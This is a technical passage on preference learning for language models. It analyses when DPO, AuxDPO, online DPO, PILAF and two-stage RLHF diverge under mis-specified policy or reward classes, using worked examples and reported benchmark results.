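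Take one pair of responses. People prefer the first with probability $p^*$, and an implicit reward $r$ predicts probability $p_r$. The expected loss on this pair is the entropy of $p^*$ plus the divergence $d(p^*\,\|\,p_r)$ between the two probabilities. The entropy doesn't depend on the policy, so only the divergence matters. If the dataset contains $n(x,y,y')$ comparisons of responses $y$ and $y'$ to prompt $x$, the implicit reward that DPO learns is

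$$\hat r_{\text{DPO}}=\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal F_\Pi}\ \sum_{x,y,y'} n(x,y,y')\; d\big(p^*(y\succ y'\mid x)\,\|\,p_r(y\succ y'\mid x)\big).$$

Gopalan and colleagues describe this as a projection in which DPO finds the point in the implicit reward class closest to the true reward, with each pair weighted by its number of comparisons. If the class contains the true reward, all the divergences can be zero at once and the weights make no difference. Otherwise, a better fit on some pairs means a worse fit on others, and the weights determine which pairs DPO fits better.

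Two-stage RLHF fits its reward model by solving the same problem over $\mathcal F$. When $\mathcal F$ contains the true reward, the solution doesn't depend on the counts, as long as the comparisons connect all the responses.

The loss also weights pairs by how evenly people are split. For a small error $e$ in the reward gap, the divergence is about $\tfrac12p^*(1-p^*)e^2$. The factor $p^*(1-p^*)$ is 0.25 when people are evenly split and 0.105 when the true gap is 2, so the same error adds less than half as much to the loss on the more one-sided pair.

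With an exact reward, the second stage of RLHF projects the optimal policy $\pi^*$ onto the policy class. It minimises $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which weights errors by how often the trained policy produces each response. DPO also approximates $\pi^*$, but it measures distance over the comparisons in the dataset.

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also treats DPO as a method for predicting preferences, and examines how closely its score differences can approximate the true log-odds. But predicting preferences better does not necessarily lead to better responses. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) plots DPO loss against win rate, the probability that a judge prefers a policy's response to one from the starting model. Some policies in the plot have both a lower loss and a lower win rate than others.

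### An example in which DPO makes the policy worse

Gopalan and colleagues give an example with the same policy class as the earlier three-response example, but with a higher reward for B. The rewards of A, B and C are now 1, 2 and 0. Each policy has one parameter $\theta$ and gives the three responses probabilities proportional to

$$(e^{\theta},\ e^{-\theta},\ 1).$$

The reference policy has $\theta=0$, so it gives each response a probability of one third and has an expected reward of 1. Up to a constant, the implicit rewards are $t$, $-t$ and 0, where $t=\beta\theta$. DPO therefore has a single number with which to match three reward gaps:

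| Gap | True value | Implicit value | Best $t$ for this pair alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A minus B | −1 | $2t$ | −0.5 |
| B minus C | 2 | $-t$ | −2 |
| A minus C | 1 | $t$ | 1 |

Comparisons of A with C favour a positive $t$, because people really do prefer A to C. But in this class, any policy that makes A more likely relative to C also makes B less likely relative to C. If most of the comparisons are between A and C, DPO raises $\theta$ and takes probability away from the best response. The expected reward is

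$$\frac{e^\theta+2e^{-\theta}}{1+e^\theta+e^{-\theta}},$$

which is below 1 for every positive $\theta$. At $\theta=0.5$ it is about 0.88.

The table below shows what DPO does with different mixes of comparisons when $\beta=1$. Gopalan and colleagues ran the 5 : 5 : 50 and 1 : 1 : 1 mixes, and the other rows follow from the same loss.

| A–B : B–C : A–C | $\theta$ | Probabilities of A, B, C | Expected reward | Regularised value |
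|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| A–C only | 1.00 | 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| 5 : 5 : 50 | 0.40 | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| No training | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| A–B only | −0.50 | 0.19, 0.51, 0.31 | 1.20 | 1.12 |
| 1 : 2 : 0 | −1.00 | 0.09, 0.67, 0.24 | 1.42 | 1.15 |
| B–C only | −2.00 | 0.02, 0.87, 0.12 | 1.75 | 1.09 |

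With the 5 : 5 : 50 mix, DPO ranks A first and B last, although B is the best response. The policy improves when most comparisons are between A and B. The best policy in the class has $\theta\approx-1.0$ and a value of 1.15. Two-stage RLHF finds it from any mix that connects the three responses, including 5 : 5 : 50. DPO reaches it with the 1 : 2 : 0 mix, but only by luck, since a developer would need to know the true rewards to choose that mix. With comparisons of B and C only, DPO overshoots. Its expected reward is the highest in the table, but the added KL penalty is larger than the gain in reward over the best policy.

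More data doesn't help, because the solution depends only on the proportions of the three comparisons. Coverage isn't the problem either, because the reference policy gives every response a probability of one third, so no policy can make a response more than three times as likely as the reference does. Song and colleagues argued in 2024 that DPO needs such a bound to guarantee reaching the optimal policy. This example shows that the bound isn't enough when the policy class is too small.

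The result is also worse than a known side effect of DPO, in which the preferred and rejected responses both become less likely but the rejected one falls further. Here the best response becomes less likely while a worse one becomes more likely. Two-stage RLHF with an exact reward can't lower the expected reward below the reference policy's if the policy class contains the reference policy. The reference policy has no KL penalty, so its value equals its expected reward. The best policy in the class has at least that value after subtracting its KL penalty, so its expected reward must be at least as high.

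Running reinforcement learning after DPO might not undo the damage. At $\beta=0.1$, DPO on the 5 : 5 : 50 mix gives $\theta\approx4$, where the policy gives A 98% of the time and B 0.03%. From there, gradient ascent on the true regularised value raises $\theta$ to a local maximum near $\theta=10$, where the value is 0.89. The best policy is near $\theta=-20$ and has a value of 1.89. Gradient ascent from the reference policy would have moved $\theta$ towards it.

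### What RLHF does when beta is large

Gopalan and colleagues explain the difference between the methods by looking at large $\beta$, where the policy stays close to the reference. For small changes in the parameters, the expected reward is roughly linear and the KL penalty roughly quadratic. Let $\theta_0$ be the parameters of the reference policy, and let $s(x,y)$ be the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ at $\theta_0$. This vector shows how each parameter changes the log-probability of a response. Then

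$$V(\theta)\approx V(\theta_0)+g^\top(\theta-\theta_0)-\frac{\beta}{2}(\theta-\theta_0)^\top F(\theta-\theta_0),$$

$$g=\mathbb E_{\text{ref}}[r^*s],\qquad F=\mathbb E_{\text{ref}}[ss^\top].$$

The averages are over prompts and over responses from the reference policy. The maximum of this quadratic is at

$$\theta_{\text{RLHF}}\approx\theta_0+\frac1\beta F^{-1}g,$$

with a pseudo-inverse if $F$ has no inverse. This is a *natural-gradient* step. An ordinary gradient step follows $g$ and measures distance in the parameters, while a natural-gradient step measures distance by how much the policy's output distribution changes. In the example, $s$ is $(1,-1,0)$ for the three responses, so $g=(1-2)/3=-1/3$, $F=2/3$, and the step is $-1/(2\beta)$.

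The reward affects the step only through $g$. Adding a function $\delta$ to the reward leaves $g$ unchanged if $\mathbb E_{\text{ref}}[\delta s]=0$, so two-stage RLHF takes the same step. Such functions form a *null space*. For an unrestricted policy class, the null space contains only functions that depend only on the prompt, which never affect the policy. A smaller class has a larger null space because fewer differences between rewards affect its policies.

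In the example, $\delta$ is in the null space whenever it gives A and B the same amount. The true reward splits into two parts:

$$(1,2,0)=-\tfrac12(1,-1,0)+(\tfrac32,\tfrac32,0).$$

The first part is an implicit reward, with $t=-0.5$, and it alone determines the RLHF step. The second part makes A and B better than C by the same amount. A small change in $\theta$ moves probability between A and B and leaves C's probability almost unchanged, so the second part has no effect on RLHF. But it affects what people choose when they compare A with C. DPO can fit those choices only by changing $t$, so it raises $t$ to account for a preference unrelated to whether A is better than B.

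Gopalan and colleagues prove that this split always exists. Among the rewards that lead to the same RLHF step, the linearised implicit reward has the smallest mean square under the reference policy. For large $\beta$, two-stage RLHF is therefore a least-squares fit of the implicit reward to the true reward, weighted by the reference policy's probabilities.

DPO should do well when the compared pairs come from the reference policy and the reward gaps are small, because the sigmoid is then nearly linear over the relevant range and DPO solves almost the same least-squares problem. With equal numbers of all three comparisons, exact least squares gives $t=-0.5$, and DPO's $-0.43$ differs only because the sigmoid curves.

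The setup in Gopalan and colleagues' paper has the pairs coming from the reference policy, which in this example would make all three comparisons equally common. DPO would then improve the policy. The reversal needs pairs from somewhere else, as when a developer trains on a public dataset of other models' responses. (Shi and colleagues' example does use pairs from the reference policy, and its gap appears only at small $\beta$.)

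Balancing the comparisons does not always fix the problem. Suppose $\beta=1$ and the reference policy has $\theta=2$, so it produces A with probability 87% and has an expected reward of 0.90. With equal numbers of the three comparisons, DPO lowers $\theta$ to 1.57 and the expected reward to 0.87, while two-stage RLHF raises $\theta$ to about 2.65 and the expected reward to 0.94. If the pairs came from this reference policy instead, DPO would also raise $\theta$, to 2.43.

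### How AuxDPO changes the fit

AuxDPO, the method that Gopalan and colleagues propose, gives DPO a way to fit the part of the reward that the policy can't act on. It adds an adjustable offset $\delta$ to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset and trains the offsets together with the policy. The loss for one comparison becomes

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)+\delta(x,y_w)-\delta(x,y_l)\big).$$

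Without a constraint, the offsets could fit every comparison and leave the policy unchanged. AuxDPO therefore restricts them to the null space, so the policy must account for everything that affects the RLHF step, and the offsets can account for the rest. After training, the developer needs only the policy.

In the example, $t=-0.5$ with offsets of 1.5, 1.5 and 0 fits all three comparisons exactly, so their proportions no longer affect the solution. Gopalan and colleagues got $\theta=-0.50$ from both the 5 : 5 : 50 and the 1 : 1 : 1 mix, with an expected reward of 1.20. On the 5 : 5 : 50 mix, they also tried two variants of DPO: IPO, which replaces the logistic loss with a squared one, and DPOP, which adds a penalty for making preferred responses less likely. Both moved the policy in the wrong direction, though less far than DPO, and ended with an expected reward of 0.97.

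The theorem for AuxDPO guarantees a policy close to that of two-stage RLHF only when $\beta$ is large enough. In their conference slides, Gopalan and colleagues describe the analysis as the limit $\beta\to\infty$. The required $\beta$ depends on the curvature of the policy's log-probabilities, which would be hard to measure for a language model.

In the example, the approximation works well at $\beta=10$, where the best policy has $\theta=-0.053$ and AuxDPO gives $-0.050$. At $\beta=1$, the best $\theta$ is about $-1.0$, twice as far from the reference as AuxDPO's, but the loss in value is only about 0.03.

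The approximation fails badly with rewards 1, 1 and 0. This reward function lies entirely in the null space, so AuxDPO fits it using only the offsets and, like DPO, leaves the policy at the reference for every $\beta$. AuxDPO therefore does not fix the failure in the example Shi and colleagues used to prove their theorem.

The theorem and the algorithm that runs on language models also differ in the data they assume. The theorem assumes that people compare all possible responses, which makes the null space large, but a real dataset covers very few of them. The largest model in the experiments had 8 billion parameters, and UltraFeedback, one of the training datasets, has about 340,000 comparisons. Each response contributes one gradient vector $s$ with 8 billion entries. So few vectors in such a large space will usually be linearly independent, in which case only zero offsets satisfy the constraint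 exactly and AuxDPO would be the same as DPO.

For large models, Gopalan and colleagues replace the exact constraint with a penalty on each batch and add a small term that keeps the offsets away from zero. This may work well in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover it. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the penalty version reserved about three times as much memory as DPO on most of the GPUs.

### What the AuxDPO experiments measured

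Gopalan and colleagues compared AuxDPO with DPO, IPO and DPOP on Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B. The benchmarks were RewardBench v2, which supplies prompts with better and worse responses, and MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with ten options per question. They turned the exam into preference data by pairing the correct answer with an incorrect one.

The in-domain tests used 80% of a benchmark for training and the rest for testing. The transfer tests used UltraFeedback for training and the benchmark for testing. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy from the starting model, with DPO first and AuxDPO second.

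| Model | MMLU-Pro, in-domain | MMLU-Pro, transfer | RewardBench v2, in-domain | RewardBench v2, transfer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.1 / 63.3 | 8.2 / 14.3 | 56.0 / 66.7 | 14.3 / 32.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 39.6 / 45.8 | 6.3 / 12.5 | 77.2 / 86.4 | 14.1 / 43.3 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 53.1 / 61.8 | 11.3 / 22.2 | 55.1 / 65.3 | −8.2 / 18.4 |

AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve cases, with the largest gains on RewardBench v2 after training on UltraFeedback. It did not always beat the other methods; on the MMLU-Pro transfer test with Llama 3.2 1B, IPO scored 14.6 and AuxDPO scored 12.5.

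Accuracy in these tests means ranking accuracy, which is how often the model scores the better response above the worse one. The model doesn't have to write anything. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) compared a similar measure, the accuracy of the implicit reward, with the win rates of the trained policies. It found little or no correlation for DPO and a weak one for IPO. The IPO correlation arose only because larger models did better on both measures, and it disappeared among models of the same size. I therefore put little weight on the ranking results as evidence that AuxDPO produces better responses.

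One test did use generated answers. Llama 3.1 8B answered 25.4% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly before training. After training on UltraFeedback, its score rose to 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO, 32.6% with DPOP and 39.3% with AuxDPO. In-domain training raised the scores to 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. In some subjects, DPO on UltraFeedback made the model worse. Its biology score fell from 55.9% to 52.4%, while AuxDPO raised it to 75.1%.

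The exam results are better evidence than the ranking results, because the model had to produce the answers. But exam accuracy is not the regularised value, and UltraFeedback is a general preference dataset, so the mis-specification theory doesn't directly predict how much exam scores should rise.

In the most relevant experiment, Gopalan and colleagues varied the size of the policy class by training the last 25%, 50% or 75% of a model's layers, or the whole model, with 20 random seeds for each setting. For the in-domain tests on the two smaller models, they also trained only the last layer, or only a small set of added parameters within it. AuxDPO had a clear advantage over DPO in these most restricted settings. That advantage would be expected if mis-specification were causing DPO's errors, but the scores were again ranking accuracies.

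Another explanation is that the offsets absorb unusual labels that would otherwise distort the policy, which could help even if the policy class were large enough. Comparing AuxDPO with two-stage RLHF would help to distinguish between the explanations, since AuxDPO is supposed to move the policy towards the RLHF solution. Gopalan and colleagues compared it only with other direct methods.

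## Whether comparing fresh samples repairs direct training

When the policy class is too small, the policy that DPO returns depends on which pairs people compared. One possible explanation is that the data is stale, since ordinary DPO trains on responses collected beforehand, many of which the current policy would rarely write. Online DPO instead samples two responses from the current policy, gets a label for them, updates the policy and repeats. Fresh pairs repair some of DPO's failures but not all, because the loss also matters.

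### A squared loss with the right gradient

With the right loss, fresh pairs would be enough. The implicit reward $\hat r_\theta$ is $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so the regularised value is the average of $r^*-\hat r_\theta$ over the policy's own responses. Changing $\theta$ changes this average through the sampling probabilities and through $\hat r_\theta$ itself. The change through $\hat r_\theta$ averages to zero, because the probabilities always sum to 1. At each prompt this leaves

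$$\nabla V=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r^*(y)-\hat r_\theta(y))\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

Now draw another response $y'$ independently from the same policy. Write $g^*=r^*(y)-r^*(y')$ for the true reward gap and $\hat g$ for the implicit one. Subtracting the value of $r^*-\hat r_\theta$ at $y'$ doesn't change the average, again because the probabilities sum to 1. Averaging over the two orders of the pair gives

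$$\nabla V=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(g^*-\hat g)\,(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y'))\big].$$

This is also the gradient of a squared loss. If $\bar\pi$ is a frozen copy of the current policy, then

$$\nabla V=-\frac{1}{4\beta}\,\nabla\,\mathbb E_{y,y'\sim\bar\pi}\big[(g^*-\hat g)^2\big].$$

Shi and colleagues' derivation of this identity does not require the policy class to contain $\pi^*$. Direct training with this loss would therefore be gradient ascent on $V$ within the class, like the second stage of RLHF with a perfect reward model. It could still stop at a local maximum, as any gradient method can. The pairs have to be redrawn after every update, because pairs from the starting policy give the right direction only for the first step.

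### Why online DPO moves in a different direction

Online DPO's gradient has the same form, except that a difference in probabilities, $\sigma(g^*)-\sigma(\hat g)$, replaces the difference in gaps, $g^*-\hat g$. For small errors this is about $\sigma'(\hat g)(g^*-\hat g)$, so the logistic loss gives each pair an extra weight $\sigma'(\hat g)$. This weight shrinks as the implicit gap grows, falling to 0.018 at a gap of 4.

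The logistic loss saturates for large errors. If the true gap is 12 and the implicit gap is 4, the squared loss acts on an error of 8, while DPO acts on a difference in probabilities of only 0.018.

A developer can't simply switch to the squared loss, because labels record which response was chosen, not the reward gap. The worse of two responses wins about once in 3,000 comparisons if the gap is 8, and about once in 163,000 if it is 12. The developer could estimate $\sigma(g^*)$ from many labels on one pair, then take the log-odds to estimate the gap. But no finite number of labels gives an unbiased estimate of the gap, because the expected value of any statistic computed from $n$ choices is a polynomial in the preference probability, and the log-odds is not.

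### How PILAF corrects the weights

Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, keep the logistic loss and change the sampling instead. To cancel the weight $\sigma'(\hat g)$, they need to draw each pair with probability proportional to $\pi_\theta(y)\pi_\theta(y')/\sigma'(\hat g)$. This is practical because

$$\frac{1}{\sigma'(\hat g)}=2+e^{\hat g}+e^{-\hat g}.$$

The constant 2 corresponds to ordinary pairs from the current policy. The exponentials correspond to pairs with one response from each of two altered policies:

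$$\pi^+\propto\pi_\theta\,e^{\hat r_\theta}\propto\pi_\theta^{1+\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{-\beta},\qquad \pi^-\propto\pi_\theta\,e^{-\hat r_\theta}\propto\pi_\theta^{1-\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}.$$

The policy $\pi^+$ amplifies the changes training has made so far, and $\pi^-$ partly reverses them. With the right mixture of ordinary and altered pairs, online DPO follows $\nabla V$ to first order, apart from a step size that varies between prompts. When prompts share parameters in a small policy class, these step sizes can affect the final policy, because improving responses to one prompt may worsen responses to another. The theoretical version of PILAF reweights the prompts to prevent this, but the practical version does not.

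Shi and colleagues work out what the first-order correction misses. Suppose the true rewards lie between 0 and $R$, and every implicit gap is within $\delta$ of the true one. At each prompt, the gradient of the online DPO loss then equals the gradient of

$$\frac{2\beta}{Z_\theta}\Big\{-V+\frac{1}{4\beta}\,\mathbb E\big[\varepsilon\,(g^*-\hat g)^2\big]\Big\},\qquad |\varepsilon|\le\frac{\delta}{6\sqrt3\,\sigma'(R+\delta)}.$$

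Here $Z_\theta$ sets the step size, and the average is over frozen samples from the current policy. $\varepsilon$ is the relative error remaining in a pair's weight. When $R=1$, the bound is about 5% for $\delta=0.1$ and 92% for $\delta=1$.

If the policy class contains $\pi^*$, the gap errors can shrink to zero during training, and the distortion then disappears. If the class is too small, $\delta$ stays above some minimum. For example, with true rewards of 1, 1 and 0, every linear policy has an error of 1 or more in at least one gap. The correction is therefore least reliable when the policy class is too small, which is also when DPO most needs it.

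Feng and colleagues tested a simplified version of the PILAF sampler on Llama 3.1 8B with $\beta=0.1$. It draws ordinary pairs half the time and altered pairs otherwise, and approximates $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ token by token, using 1.5 times the usual computation for generation. They used an 8-billion-parameter reward model both in place of human labellers and to score the results. When they collected new pairs at every training step, the final regularised value was −6.42 with PILAF and −7.11 with ordinary sampling. When they collected pairs once per pass over the prompts, it was −12.30 with PILAF and −13.68 with ordinary sampling.

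Shi and colleagues considered PILAF close enough to ordinary sampling at $\beta=0.1$ to use ordinary pairs in their language-model experiments. This approximation may not hold late in training. Feng and colleagues' once-per-pass policy had a KL divergence of 25 from the reference, which makes its average implicit reward 2.5, enough for $e^{\hat r_\theta}$ to change the sampling substantially. Their experiments compare samplers and don't include two-stage RLHF, so they don't show whether online DPO reaches the best policy in its class.

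### Where fresh pairs help and where they fail

The three-response examples allow an exact check. The policies are again linear, with probabilities proportional to $(e^\theta,e^{-\theta},1)$, and the reference policy is uniform. The table gives regularised values. Offline DPO uses equal numbers of the three comparisons, except in the row for rewards 1, 2 and 0, where it uses the 5 : 5 : 50 mix.

| True rewards of A, B, C | $\beta$ | Reference policy | Offline DPO | Online DPO | Best in class |
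|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.1 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.890 | 0.890 |
| 1, 2, 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 12, 12, 0 | 1 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 8.00 | 9.93 |
| 24, 12, 0 | 1 | 12.00 | 15.60 | 20.34 | 20.34 |

For rewards 1, 1 and 0, stale data was the problem. The reference policy is still a stationary point, but an unstable one. Once noise makes A slightly more likely than B, the policy produces more pairs of A and C than of B and C, and training on their labels moves it further towards A.

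Fresh pairs also fix the example from Gopalan and colleagues with rewards 1, 2 and 0. Starting from the reference policy, online DPO settles at $\theta\approx-0.87$, close to the best value of about −1.0. With PILAF pairs, training would settle at −0.73, so a first-order correction can make the result slightly worse when the gap errors are large.

Shi and colleagues use an example with rewards of 12, 12 and 0 to prove that online DPO does not always help. They set $\beta=1$ and bound the parameter so that neither A nor B can be more than $e^4\approx55$ times as likely as the other. They compute the gradients numerically over the whole allowed range. Online DPO, even with the PILAF sampler, stops at the uniform policy, as offline DPO does. Two-stage RLHF with the true reward goes to the edge of the range and gains almost 2 in value.

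Saturation explains the failure. With rewards $g$, $g$ and 0, a small move away from the reference policy grows under the true gradient if $\beta<g/3$. Under online DPO it grows only if

$$\beta<\tfrac23\tanh(g/2),$$

with either ordinary or PILAF pairs. At $g=1$ the two thresholds are 0.333 and 0.308, so the methods nearly agree. At $g=12$ they are 4 and 0.667. Raising the rewards further barely changes the labels, because people already choose A or B over C almost every time, so online DPO's threshold never exceeds 2/3.

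The case with rewards 24, 12 and 0 has the same policies and the same bound, but Shi and colleagues also give the reward model the matching class. Two-stage RLHF then learns the same reward as offline DPO and returns the same policy, with a value of 15.60. Online DPO with ordinary pairs does better than both. In the fixed dataset, comparisons of B and C are as common as those of A and C and pull the policy back towards B. In the online data, comparisons of B and C become rare as B becomes rare, and the policy reaches the edge of the range, with a value of 20.34.

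Comparing fresh samples gives online DPO an advantage over RLHF as usually defined, but online DPO also receives labels that the reward model was not trained on. A developer could retrain the reward model on fresh pairs too.

### Coverage is a different problem

The best-known theoretical argument for fresh samples concerns coverage, meaning how well the training data represents the responses a trained policy might give. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) compares offline DPO with two-stage RLHF, whose second stage samples from the current policy. Both methods can learn a reward that is accurate on average over the reference policy's responses but wrong elsewhere.

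In their example, the reference policy produces only two of three possible responses. If DPO slightly underestimates the rewards of those two, their probabilities sum to less than 1. The remaining probability goes to the third response, which makes the KL divergence infinite and the regularised value $-\infty$. RLHF avoids this as long as the reward model's outputs are bounded, because its second stage applies the KL penalty to the policy's own samples.

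Song and colleagues bound each method's loss by a multiple of $C\sqrt\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared reward error on the reference policy's responses. For DPO, $C$ is the largest factor by which any policy could raise a response's probability above the reference. For RLHF, $C$ covers only policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference, so it can be much smaller.

Neither bound removes the loss from a small policy class. Better coverage lowers $C$, but the class keeps DPO's $\varepsilon$ above zero.

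Song and colleagues also propose HyPO, which adds to DPO a KL penalty computed on fresh, unlabelled samples. In a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49. It would not help in the case with rewards 1, 1 and 0, because the penalty pulls the policy towards the reference, and offline DPO already leaves the policy there.

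Later work weakens the coverage requirement or explains how fresh data meets it. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) changes one line of DPO to use a chi-squared penalty, and proves a guarantee that requires offline data to cover only a single good policy. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, show that each round of online DPO can improve the coverage of the next. A learner limited to pairs from the starting policy may need on the order of $C/\epsilon^2$ comparisons to bring the parameters within $\epsilon$ of the optimum, where $C$ now measures how poorly that policy covers the optimal one. Online DPO needs roughly the larger of $R^2/\epsilon^2$ and $C\log(R/\epsilon)$, where $R$ bounds the size of the parameters.

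This theorem assumes that the policy class contains $\pi^*$, and Kim and colleagues note that an additional error remains if it does not. Their result is therefore about reaching $\pi^*$ with fewer labels when the class contains it.

Aggressive updates on mostly fresh samples can make the policy oscillate or collapse onto a few responses, even when the policy class is unrestricted. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) show this in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* for loops in which each round's policy influences the next round's samples and reference policy. The collapse can happen even when a scalar reward fits the preferences perfectly.

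### Squared losses in practice

Online IPO uses a squared loss and needs only preference labels, which are 1 or 0 for each pair and average to the preference probability $p^*$. Shi and colleagues show that the loss has the same gradient as fitting the implicit gap $\hat g$ to $p^*-\tfrac12$. The labels give an unbiased estimate of this target, but the target is not the reward gap.

The same steps show that if the pairs come from the current policy, online IPO follows the gradient of a regularised value. The reward for each response in that value is its probability of beating a response from a frozen copy of the policy. This fits the finding in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) that online IPO amounts to self-play, with the policy competing against itself until it reaches an equilibrium. The paper labels the pairs with a trained preference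 model, which predicts the winner of each pair without scoring the responses separately.

Online IPO's targets never exceed 1/2, so they still saturate when reward gaps are large. With rewards of 12, 12 and 0 and $\beta=1$, online IPO also stays at the reference policy. Reducing $\beta$ to 1/4 to allow for the smaller targets doesn't change this.

*REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) fits reward gaps directly with a squared loss, so it needs an explicit reward function that it can query for every response. It measures the log-ratios against the previous round's policy, not a fixed reference. Kim and colleagues point out that if every round is solved exactly, $K$ rounds give a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{Kr/\beta}$, which concentrates on the highest-reward responses as $K$ grows. They suggest keeping the original reference policy, or subtracting from the next round's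 target the implicit reward already learned.

When the reference policy is fixed and both responses are drawn from the current policy, REBEL's loss is the squared loss in the identity, with the learned reward in place of $r^*$. It can then be used for the second stage of RLHF, as Shi and colleagues do on the RLHF side of their experiments. It avoids the distortion that the logistic loss causes in a small policy class, but any error in the reward model carries over to the policy.

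## When the reward class is too small

Any error in a reward model carries over to the policy trained on it, and DPO has no separate reward model to get wrong. Shi and colleagues turn this into a theorem. If the policy class contains the optimal policy but the reward class does not contain the true reward, then with unlimited data

$$V(\pi_{\text{RLHF}})\ \le\ V(\pi_{\text{DPO}})=V(\pi^*).$$

Since $\pi^*$ is in the policy class, DPO can fit every preference probability exactly, so it returns $\pi^*$ from any mix of comparisons that connects all the responses. No policy has a higher value than $\pi^*$, so two-stage RLHF can at best match DPO.

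In the example with rewards 1, 1 and 0 and a linear reward class, RLHF falls well short of a tie, with a value of 0.667 against 0.959 at $\beta=0.1$. If the policy class is unrestricted, RLHF with a reward class that is too small always does worse than $\pi^*$, because its second stage returns $\pi^*$ only when the learned reward matches the true one up to a constant for each prompt. With a smaller policy class, RLHF can still return $\pi^*$ despite the error in the reward. If the class contained only $\pi^*$ and the reference policy, for example, the reward model would only have to rank those two correctly.

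### What the reward model discards

A more general reason to distrust the extra stage, given by Swamy and colleagues and repeated by Shi and colleagues, is that learning the reward can only lose information. Everything the developer knows about people's preferences is already in the comparisons. The second stage generates many new responses, but the reward model scores them, so they add no information about people's preferences.

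The linear reward model learns a constant reward both when the true rewards are 1, 1 and 0 and when people are indifferent between all three responses. No second stage can distinguish these two populations from the learned reward, but DPO with an unrestricted policy class gives them different policies.

But DPO also compresses the comparisons into a network, and with linear policies it too returns the reference policy for both populations. The information argument shows that an ideal learner would never need a separate reward model, but not that DPO is such a learner. The theorem's result depends on the assumption that the policy class contains $\pi^*$.

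### A constant that more data does not remove

Nika and colleagues try to put numbers on the comparison for linear rewards and log-linear policies. They measure $G$, the shortfall in expected true reward, with no KL penalty. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest error of the best linear approximation to the true reward, $n$ the number of comparisons, and $d_R$ and $d_P$ the numbers of reward and policy features. Leaving out logarithms and factors for how well the data cover the features, their bounds are

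$$G_{\text{RLHF}}\le D+O\big(\sqrt{d_R/n}\big)+2\epsilon,$$

$$G_{\text{DPO}}\le D+O\Big(\frac{d_P}{\beta n}\Big)+\min\big\{2\epsilon,\ O\big(\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta^*}\|\pi^*)\big)\big\}.$$

$D$ is the expected reward lost by training for the regularised value when the policy is scored on expected reward alone. Its size differs between the methods, but it is at most $\beta$ times the divergence of the highest-reward policy from the reference policy. $\pi_{\theta^*}$ is the best log-linear policy.

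With $\epsilon=0.05$, the RLHF bound stays above 0.1 at any sample size. For DPO, Nika and colleagues suggest setting $\beta$ to about $1/\sqrt n$, which makes every term in the DPO bound shrink like $1/\sqrt n$ if the divergences stay bounded. They conclude that DPO has the advantage when the reward is non-realisable.

### What survives of the comparison

These are upper bounds, so a larger bound doesn't imply a larger loss. In the example with rewards 1, 1 and 0, the best linear approximation is off by 1/2, which makes the constant 1. RLHF actually loses 1/3 of a point of expected reward, a third of the bound, and no amount of data removes that loss.

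The constant can also be too low. Suppose the reward must be a weight times a single feature, and that A, B and C have feature values 1, 0.1 and 0 and true rewards 0.6, 0 and 0.1. A weight of 0.6 is within 0.1 of the truth for every response, so $2\epsilon=0.2$. Suppose also that people compare only B with C. They slightly prefer C, which only a negative weight can fit. Nika and colleagues keep rewards between 0 and 1, so maximum likelihood gives a weight of zero, and the second stage returns the reference policy. If that policy is uniform, its expected true reward is 0.37 below that of A. The other terms in the bound vanish as $n$ grows and $\beta$ shrinks, so the bound would limit this loss to 0.2.

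The proof is wrong where it reuses the argument from the theorem for realisable rewards, which relies on the fitted reward converging to the true one. When the reward class is too small, the fitted reward need not converge even to the good approximation that defines $\epsilon$.

The DPO bound also has problems. Its section first assumes that the optimal policy is log-linear, which makes the divergence between $\pi_{\theta^*}$ and $\pi^*$ zero, removes the extra term, and leaves no need to tune $\beta$. The proof drops this assumption and allows $\pi^*$ to lie outside the policy class. But the theorem still relies on a condition from a lemma about linear true rewards, and it takes its sampling error from a setting in which DPO converges to $\pi^*$. When the policy class is too small, DPO may not converge even to $\pi_{\theta^*}$.

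A smaller $\beta$ does not necessarily shrink the extra term either. By the identity for the value loss, $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\theta^*}\|\pi^*)$ is exactly the loss that the policy class forces. As $\beta$ falls, this loss goes to zero only if the class contains policies with nearly the highest possible reward. Nika and colleagues limit the length of the policy's parameter vector to some $B$, which limits the log-odds between any two responses to $2B$. With $B=1$ and two responses worth 1 and 0, the better response has a probability of at most 88%, so the forced loss approaches 0.12 as $\beta$ falls.

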